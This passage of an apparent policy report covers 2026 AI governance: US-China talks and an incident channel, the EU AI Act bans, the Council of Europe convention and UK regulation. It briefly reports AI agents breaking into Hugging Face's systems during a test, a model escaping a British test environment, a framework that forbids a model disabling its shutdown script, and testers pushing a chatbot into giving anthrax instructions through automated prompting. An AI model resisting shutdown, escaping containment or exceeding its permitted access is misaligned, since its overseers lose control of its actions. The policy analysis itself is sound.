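The same commentary shows how limited that cooperation might be. Zheng opposes a general pause in research and suspects American companies may be using safety warnings partly to strengthen their position. He would also keep model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data out of any cooperation. Many American officials would probably want the same exclusions, which would make a strict red line harder to verify. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies of the kind Anthropic advocates.

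The wording is weak evidence of a new commitment. Much of the principle on loss of control in version 3.0 repeats Xi's July speech nearly word for word, including the bottom line, the prevention of misuse and the promise of human control. Chinese agencies routinely copy a leader's phrases into policy documents, so the same sentence may appear in several places because officials followed the leader's text, rather than because each agency separately decided to support an international limit.

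The language is also useful to China whether or not it wants a treaty. It lets China appear responsible beside an American government that mocks warnings about AI, and present its objections to chip controls as part of a safety policy. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. A government with that view can sincerely worry about loss of control and still prefer to manage the risk through its own regulators.

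Domestic usage explains the choice of words better, but it doesn't easily explain the technical detail in version 3.0. China seems ready to discuss loss of control and would find it hard to oppose a statement that humans must remain in charge. There is much less evidence that it would accept foreign inspection or stop a Chinese company from releasing a competitive model. Other governments could find out more by asking China to agree to an international ban on one behaviour from its own framework, such as disabling a shutdown script, with a test that each side could run on the other's models.

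## The Trump-Xi talks of 2026

The United States and China had agreed on one narrow limit on AI before Trump returned to office. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Both governments announced that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they also agreed that AI should never start a major military action by itself. China is not known to have confirmed this agreement.

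### Beijing, May

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet the White House released two days later, covers aircraft, beef, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI. Asked about AI at a press briefing in Beijing on 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on it and agreed that their governments would open a dialogue on the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

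The first AI outcome of the year therefore appeared only in the Chinese account. The United States went on to hold the talks, so the American fact sheet probably omitted it because its purpose was to advertise sales and investment.

The dialogue revived talks from May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks and global governance (Sun Chenghao, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official meeting on the subject.

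Mythos, the Anthropic model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, seems to have helped end the gap. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford collection of short commentaries, that Chinese officials first suspected the warnings about Mythos were hype or a pretext for denying China access. They later began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed. That worry gives China a practical reason to discuss misuse, escalation after cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. In the same collection, Paul Triolo suggests that Washington consider letting China use such models for defence.

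The talks set no limits on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the Beijing meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, and the public record supports little more than that.

### Washington, September

In July, sources told Reuters that AI talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, the first under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). US and Chinese teams did discuss AI during trade consultations just before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent used these meetings to press for an incident channel. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security.

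The summit produced two nearly identical announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. In the American version, the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to open a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, a next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". Both governments probably called the November exchange the "next" one because they had held talks before the summit.

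The two governments' announcements differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement kept "AI". The difference is probably cosmetic, since Trump uses his term for AI in general. A formal agreement would still have to settle the terminology, because most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Otherwise, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could argue that the channel did not cover it.

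Xinhua also published a Chinese-language account of the presidents' talks. Xi said the two countries should play to their strengths "而不是相互设防" (instead of guarding against each other), which sounds like a complaint about export controls. He wanted them to continue the dialogue, prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control. In this account, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

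Trump was less accommodating in public. On the day of the talks, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Kratsios said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration was willing to discuss dangers with China, but it did not present the dialogue as a negotiation over limits. Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

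### The channel for AI incidents

The channel is the most practical result of the three summits. If American AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for an American military operation. A quick message that a company had lost control of its agents during a test might prevent retaliation. China could use the channel the same way, since a Chinese model got around a British test environment in August.

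For the alert channel to work, both governments need to know when to use it. Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. Bessent later said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

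A channel that used the definition of an incident in California's law might carry no warning of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face if nobody was hurt. A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone, and Congress has not passed a law requiring American developers to report incidents.

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow set up that link in June 1963 through a written memorandum, whose annex specified the cable route, the radio backup and the equipment each side would supply. Nothing comparable is public for the AI channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the United States and China also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. They announced this separately, and it is unclear how the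 two systems would connect.

### The November date

It is unclear whether the dialogue met on schedule. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance it. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". A week later the talks were still due, and there is no known public report of a separate session.

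The governments may still have kept to the date. Officials could have met privately, or the two sides could count the presidents' own discussion in Shenzhen as the exchange. If they do, the standard was easy to meet, because two leaders with a crowded agenda can hardly have compared methods for testing models in any detail.

### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump described an agreement that some rules would be desirable, although the headline suggests that the two leaders agreed on the rules themselves. This was still a small shift from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails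 because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and "确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下" (ensure that AI always stays under human control). That last phrase has been standard in Chinese policy documents since 2023. Xinhua presented the statement as Xi's position, not as something Trump had accepted. Trump named "超级智能" (super intelligence) as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

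The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could cover AI, but Xinhua did not report that it would.

The next day Bessent gave CNBC the most specific account of any AI outcome that year. He said both presidents accepted that people must always be "involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this one of the trip's main achievements.

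The table compares what each side has made public about AI at the three meetings.

| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing: government dialogue | Absent from the fact sheet | Announced by the foreign ministry |
| Washington: dialogue on risks and benefits | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Washington: next exchange | By November | In November |
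| Washington: incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Washington: new name for AI | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | The announcement uses "AI" |
| Shenzhen: minimum guardrails | Trump, on television | Absent from Xinhua's account |
| Shenzhen: human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, on television | Absent from Xinhua's account |
| Shenzhen: human control of AI in general | Bessent expected it to come up | Xi's stated position |

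### Has Beijing confirmed the military understanding?

By early December, China was not publicly known to have confirmed or denied the reported agreement. Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to include military decisions, but it does not amount to confirmation, since he had used much the same words in Shanghai in July, four months before the reported agreement.

China's silence has several possible explanations. The presidents may have had a brief exchange that Bessent described more firmly than Chinese officials would have. China may accept the principle but prefer to announce it in a formal document, or its military may not want a public constraint on systems it is still developing. The 2024 nuclear statement makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, because China was willing then to publish a military limit on AI right after a summit.

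Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The status of the military understanding would be much clearer if both governments included it in their accounts of that meeting.

### How close the understanding comes to a red line

If Bessent's account is right, the two presidents have named a specific act as forbidden, which the General Assembly's resolutions and the summit declarations do not do. The limit also appears to apply regardless of the benefits, so a navy could not let AI launch a major attack just because it would react faster than an admiral. In that respect, the understanding is closer to a red line than the "minimum guardrails" are.

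It has no publicly known agreed text, however, and Bessent's own wording varied within one interview. His first version covered "any military decisions", which, read literally, would rule out the automatic guns that American and Chinese warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, since a sailor may have no time to approve each shot. He then spoke of "major military actions" and finally of launching a "major military operation". These later versions are more realistic, but neither government has defined "major". A missile strike on an airbase would surely qualify, but a cyberattack that closes a port for a day or a drone attack that sinks one patrol boat is harder to classify.

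"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who approves a list of 300 targets in two minutes without checking any of them. The 2024 statement used the stronger idea of human control and applied it to an unmistakable act.

Neither side has announced any way to verify the understanding, and verification would be difficult even with goodwill. An American satellite could detect a Chinese missile launch but not whether a person had ordered it. Computer logs might show who approved an attack and how long they took, but neither military would readily open its command systems to the other. After a disastrous mistake, a government might also have a reason to lie. It could claim that a person had ordered the attack to hide a breach, or blame a machine to avoid responsibility for an attack that a general had ordered.

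No one outside the two governments is responsible for judging a breach, and neither government has announced a consequence for one. The Super Intelligence Dialogue could eventually take up these problems, but its announced purpose is to exchange views. It therefore doesn't meet even the Global Call's modest standard of formally starting negotiations.

### A first step or a free promise

Those who value such understandings argue that rivals need to communicate regularly before they can accept firmer commitments. Analysts cited by CBS News thought the September summit was important, despite its lack of breakthroughs, because it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Xiao similarly argues that the AI dialogue could help the two countries manage shared risks, build confidence in each other's technical work and keep their strategic competition from causing a crisis, even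 though it cannot end that competition.

The Cold War offers only weak evidence that small agreements lead to large ones. Less than two months after Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. But talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and the hotline and the treaty probably both came about because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the two sides into wanting results.

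The opposing view is that Trump and Xi gave up nothing. Neither government has identified a weapon, budget or military procedure that it will change. A Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so American officers may have had little to change. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. He meant this as reassurance, but it also suggests that the understanding required little of either side. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

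A promise that is easy to make can still be useful if both governments make it publicly, because critics, allies and their own officers can then hold them to it. Both governments did this with the 2024 nuclear statement, but not with the reported military understanding. An American diplomat who accused China of breaking that understanding could currently cite only an American official's television interview.

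The incident channel has a stronger case as a first step. Both governments have announced it, and each will learn something from whether the other uses it. But their record with similar arrangements is a reason for caution. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line.

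## European Union positions and the Council of Europe treaty

The European Union already had bans on some AI practices in force while the United States and China were still discussing "minimum guardrails". Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has outlawed eight practices, including social scoring, since February 2025, and two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Internationally, the EU has supported human oversight, common testing and human rights, but it is not known to have proposed a worldwide ban on any civilian practice that it outlaws at home. It has also ratified the first binding treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention that is not yet in force and does not itself ban any AI practice.

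### What Article 5 bans

The table summarises the eight original bans, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, and the two additions.

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same harm test |
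| Social scoring | Applies only if people suffer in an unrelated context, or suffer unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Allows tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | None in the text of the ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses |
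| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits | Allows the labelling of lawfully acquired data and some police uses |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Three exceptions, described below |
| Sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent (from December 2026) | Allows systems with adequate safeguards |
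| Child sexual abuse material (from December 2026) | Same, plus defences in national law |

The ban on scraping comes closest to a red line. It prohibits companies from indiscriminately copying faces from social media to build a database, even if the database would help find missing children. Most of the other bans depend on the harm, the purpose or the setting. A legal study, *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), accordingly separates absolute prohibitions from relative ones and describes Article 5's "limited restrictive scope".

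The ban on live facial recognition has the most elaborate exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They can do so only if their country's law allows it. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission and apply for it within 24 hours, but if permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

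The police must also weigh the harm that could result from not using the system against the consequences for everyone they scan. This is a sensible way to regulate a police power, but a red line is supposed to rule out this kind of weighing.

National authorities decide most cases. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding. A breach carries a fine of up to €35 million or, for larger companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, according to the fines clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. The fines took effect in August 2025, six months after the bans.

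### The bans added in 2026

The EU added the bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material to Article 5 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to its preamble, the spread of "nudification" apps had created "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". The regulation's main purpose was to make the AI Act easier to comply with, and Cooley (2026) reports that it postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to December 2027 or August 2028.

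The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026. Legislators can evidently ban a practice within months when almost nobody defends it, even while loosening other rules.

The operative text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans marketing an app intended to undress people in photographs without their consent. It also bans marketing a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it without significant technical changes. Businesses and public bodies may not use any system to make such pictures. The definition of a user in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) excludes people acting privately, so a teenager who makes such a picture at home is a matter for criminal law.

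The rule for general image generators works like a company's threshold policy. The preamble states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical capabilities. Unlike a company policy, the rule applies to every company in the EU market, and a regulator can reject a company's safeguards as inadequate.

Lawmakers could use the same wording for AI models that help people make biological weapons. Testers sometimes have to produce forbidden material to find out whether a model will, and lawmakers have already addressed this problem for child sexual abuse material. The preamble allows legitimate compliance testing where national law provides a defence. Radel-Cormann (2026) adds in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that such defences can cover medical and scientific purposes.

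### Risk management for the most capable models

All ten bans depend on what a system is for or what people do with it. The European Commission describes the original list as "a very limited set of particularly harmful uses". Its account of the most advanced models covers most of the dangers that worry the red-lines campaign, including CBRN attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control, but Article 5 mentions none of these.

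Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, imposes testing, reporting and security duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It does not prohibit any specific capability, and the Code of Practice lets developers propose how much risk is acceptable.

The AI Act bans employers from using webcams to infer whether office staff are bored, but it leaves models that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen to case-by-case judgement. The ban applies however much productivity improves, and the maximum fine for breaking it is 7 percent of turnover. A developer may sell a model that poses the pathogen risk if the remaining risk is acceptable, though the Commission can have the model withdrawn if it is unsafe. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on such models is 3 percent of turnover.

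The Act's history explains much of this. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and modelled it on product safety law, under which the rules for a product depend on its purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so legislators later wrote a separate chapter for such models. Serious help with a weapon is also harder to define than emotion detection.

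The Act also generally excludes research and testing done before a product reaches the market, although Article 55 requires developers of marketed models to consider risks from development as well. No prohibition in Article 5 covers an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems during an internal test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

### What EU institutions have said abroad

The Commission lists its international aims as leading global efforts on AI, promoting responsible governance and ensuring that international agreements "align with our approach". The last aim would protect the AI Act from a conflicting treaty. None of the three aims involves persuading other countries to adopt the Article 5 bans.

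The EU's record at international meetings is similar. None of the texts it endorsed at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi contains a prohibition, and at the UN's Geneva Dialogue it stressed human rights. The data protection official who called for worldwide safety rules at the Dialogue came closer to the campaign's position, but that official's agency does not set EU foreign policy.

Two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, went further as individuals and signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch. Benifei was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act and helped write the Act's bans. Neither the Parliament nor the Council, in which the member governments sit, is known to have adopted a text endorsing international red lines for civilian AI. The Parliament called in 2018 for negotiations on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons,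 but its foreign policy resolutions do not commit the governments.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the leaders' call of September 2026, which asks for mandatory testing and asks UN members to explore a new international institution. It is the most ambitious position on frontier AI that a head of an EU institution has publicly endorsed, though it doesn't name any system or use that should be forbidden. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists only eight of the 27 EU countries among the first signatories: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. France was missing, as Stanciuc pointed out, and so were Italy and Poland.

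The EU's rules explain part of the gap between its domestic and international positions. The AI Act is a single-market law, which the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can pass even if a few countries object. A common foreign policy position normally needs the agreement of all 27 member states. The EU also has no vote in the UN General Assembly, and the Commission needs authorisation from the Council of the EU to negotiate a treaty.

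But these obstacles should be small for a ban the EU already has. Article 5 of the AI Act applies in all 27 member states, so a proposal to outlaw social scoring worldwide would require nothing new of them. The EU seems more likely to have given such a proposal little priority. In 2026 it was busy easing the Act's burden on its own companies, and it may also have expected the United States to refuse.

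### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the treaty as covering AI systems from design to decommissioning and being open to countries outside Europe.

By 23 October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The signatories include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Five are outside Europe's human rights system: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. China did not take part in the negotiations.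 It can join only if the convention has entered into force and every party agrees to invite it.

#### One ratification out of five

A state that signs the convention shows support for it but is bound only once it ratifies. In 2026 the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). No other signatory had ratified it by 23 October.

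The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The EU is not a member, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the EU's ratification counts only once even though it covers most of the continent's population. At least three of the remaining four must come from Council of Europe members such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if four signatories had ratified the day after the October count, it could not have taken effect before February 2027, so it will miss the Global Call's deadline.

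#### National security and private companies

Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and manage risks.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a state does not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. An intelligence agency could therefore use AI to sort through millions of phone records without following the convention's rules on transparency or risk assessment, but other human rights law would still apply.

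Companies that work for public authorities have the same duties as the authorities. For other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The EU and Norway chose the first option, and Ukraine chose the second. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations toward companies through the AI Act, so ratifying required little new from developers.

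The second option matters most for the United States, where many leading developers are based. If the United States ever ratified the treaty, it could argue that its existing consumer protection and civil rights laws were appropriate measures, and no American AI company would have to change its products.

#### The clause on moratoria and bans

Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to a red line. It legally requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not require the party to adopt one.

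Two parties could both assess live facial recognition in crowds, reach opposite decisions, and still comply with the clause. One might ban it after concluding that it makes free protest impossible, while the other might let its police continue using it after deciding that a court order is enough protection. A party could break the clause by never carrying out an assessment, but hardly by reaching the wrong answer, because the clause covers only uses that the party itself considers incompatible.

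Supervision under the convention is also light, with no international inspectorate, court or fines. Governments report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations, and they settle disputes by negotiation. Each government must set up or designate an independent national oversight body. Parties that are not members of the Council of Europe must help pay for the monitoring.

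### Why the binding treaty has no red line

Governments can accept a legal obligation fairly easily if they control what it means in practice, and the Council of Europe convention gives them that control in its provisions on companies, national security and bans.

In 2021, the Council of Europe committee that prepared for the negotiations suggested that the treaty allow for moratoria or bans on uses with unacceptable risks, such as social scoring and biometric mass surveillance. The final text includes the idea of a ban but not the examples.

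The treaty does not copy Article 5 of the AI Act, probably in large part because the negotiators wanted the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel to join. Copying it would have required those countries to adopt a European list of prohibitions they had no part in writing. The EU also had reason to be cautious, because it was finishing the AI Act during the same years and a treaty with different prohibitions might have forced it to reopen the compromise behind the Act. The convention also approaches AI through human rights, so the negotiators had little reason to write rules about pathogens or models that evade shutdown.

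The defence of this approach is that a framework can come first and prohibitions later. The Council of Europe has done this before, with human cloning. It opened a general convention on biomedicine for signature in April 1997, weeks after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Nine months later it opened a protocol that bans outright the creation of a human being genetically identical to another. The protocol needed only five ratifications and took effect in 2001.

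A protocol to the AI convention could ban a single practice, as the cloning protocol did. This method has limits, since neither Germany nor the United Kingdom has joined the cloning protocol. Almost nobody was trying to sell cloned humans, whereas many governments and companies want better facial recognition and more autonomous AI.

### Whether EU bans can spread through the market

The EU's diplomacy has been modest, but supporters of its approach argue that European rules may spread without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". A global company subject to a strict EU rule may find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to make two versions of a product. When the convention opened for signature, von der Leyen went further and declared that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews. This was an exaggeration because the convention contains none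 of the Act's bans.

The Act covers companies outside Europe if their systems produce results for use there. An American firm that analyses the emotions of call-centre staff in Madrid would break the ban even if its computers were in Texas, and the fine would depend on its worldwide turnover.

Most of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act concern particular customers and settings, so a company can comply by turning down European business and still sell the same software elsewhere, for example to a call centre in Manila. The bans also do not stop police forces outside Europe from scanning crowds, or governments there from building their own social scoring systems, which never enter the European market.

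The new rule on intimate images has better prospects of spreading beyond Europe. A developer that has already trained its image generator to refuse such requests in Europe gains little by removing the protection elsewhere, where the pictures would still damage its reputation and may also be illegal. The same applies to safeguards against help with biological weapons, because developers train only a few leading models and serve them worldwide. Market pressure is therefore likely to be strongest on the models themselves, where the EU has mostly chosen risk management, and weakest on the uses it has banned.

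Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024, Meta released open AI models that could process images but withheld them from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Some developers may decide that the EU market is not worth the effort of complying with its rules, especially if they earn most of their money in the United States or China.

Other legislatures have copied the Act selectively. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 with its own list of forbidden AI practices. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also grades systems by risk but has no such list. Even if every democracy copied the Act in full, each could still repeal its version, and the EU has just shown how quickly a legislature can revise an AI law.

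## The United Kingdom from Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI summit and set up the first government institute for testing advanced models. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister called on all nations to agree that humans must always control AI. It still has no law on frontier AI. Rishi Sunak wanted to understand the technology first, Keir Starmer promised binding rules but postponed them, and Andy Burnham wants international principles before a domestic bill.

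### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak's government brought ministers, researchers and company heads to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and recognised that people might fail to keep a model aligned with human intent. Getting the United States and China to endorse the same description of the danger was a diplomatic success, but China did not join the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted six months later.

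The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to very little. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, study them together, develop their own policies and meet again. Each country could regulate according to its "national circumstances", and the Declaration did not require governments to stop companies from releasing untested models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test models before release, but this was also voluntary.

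Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests requiring sensitive national security knowledge. Sunak opposed rushing to legislate, arguing that governments could not write sensible laws about something they did not yet understand. This was reasonable in 2023, provided that laws eventually followed.

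The Institute's testers have since become very good at finding dangers. In a test described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they asked a chatbot in various ways for help with making anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it listed materials and instructions. That result would breach a red line on biological weapons. The Institute can tell the developer about it but cannot keep the model off the market, because it has no statutory power.

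### Paris and a change of name

Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Starmer's office said it was not aware of the American reasons for refusing.

Britain's stated objections to the Paris statement were fair, since it covered only civil uses of AI and set no thresholds. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was no clearer on either point. A wish to stay close to the Trump administration would explain both decisions, because the United States also rejected the Paris statement and endorsed the New Delhi declaration. No public document proves that this was the motive.

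The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Institute kept its work on the most extreme risks, although some people took the new name as a retreat from safety. Its research agenda covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter about the Institute that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

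### The missing AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament outlawed the creation of such deepfakes in 2025, but the rules for developers never reached it. In June 2025, ministers reportedly postponed those rules by at least a year to write a broader bill that also covered copyright. A year later, a speaker in a House of Lords debate said, "We know what to do," and again urged the government to legislate (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

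Burnham took office in the summer of 2026, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, offered a new argument against a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and claimed Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

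This argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the legal position. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but this is not a ban on training, and a developer can buy licences. Copyright law also does little to stop a dangerous model trained abroad from being sold in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

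Narayan (2026) was more cautious in a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons business committee, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

#### What two committees wanted

The strongest call for legislation came on 14 September 2026 from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposed a single AI regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing, prior approval for some high-risk systems and heavier duties where the risks were greater. The committee also wanted Parliament to ban some uses outright, possibly including subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, with the details left to a public consultation.

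These bans would resemble the EU's and mostly restrict people who use AI. They would also cover harms that the AI Security Institute does not focus on. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's full report, includes the example of software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The reply was six days late, and campaigners had already complained about the silence in *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on the Open Rights Group's website. They also asked Burnham to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Britain has signed.

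A second group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, focused on frontier models. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. The government had not defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable, and it could not demand access to a model or halt its release. The MPs insisted that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable, a decision that Britain had helped to leave with companies at Seoul.

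The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, was about to question Burnham on the subject in person.

### The Manchester Compact

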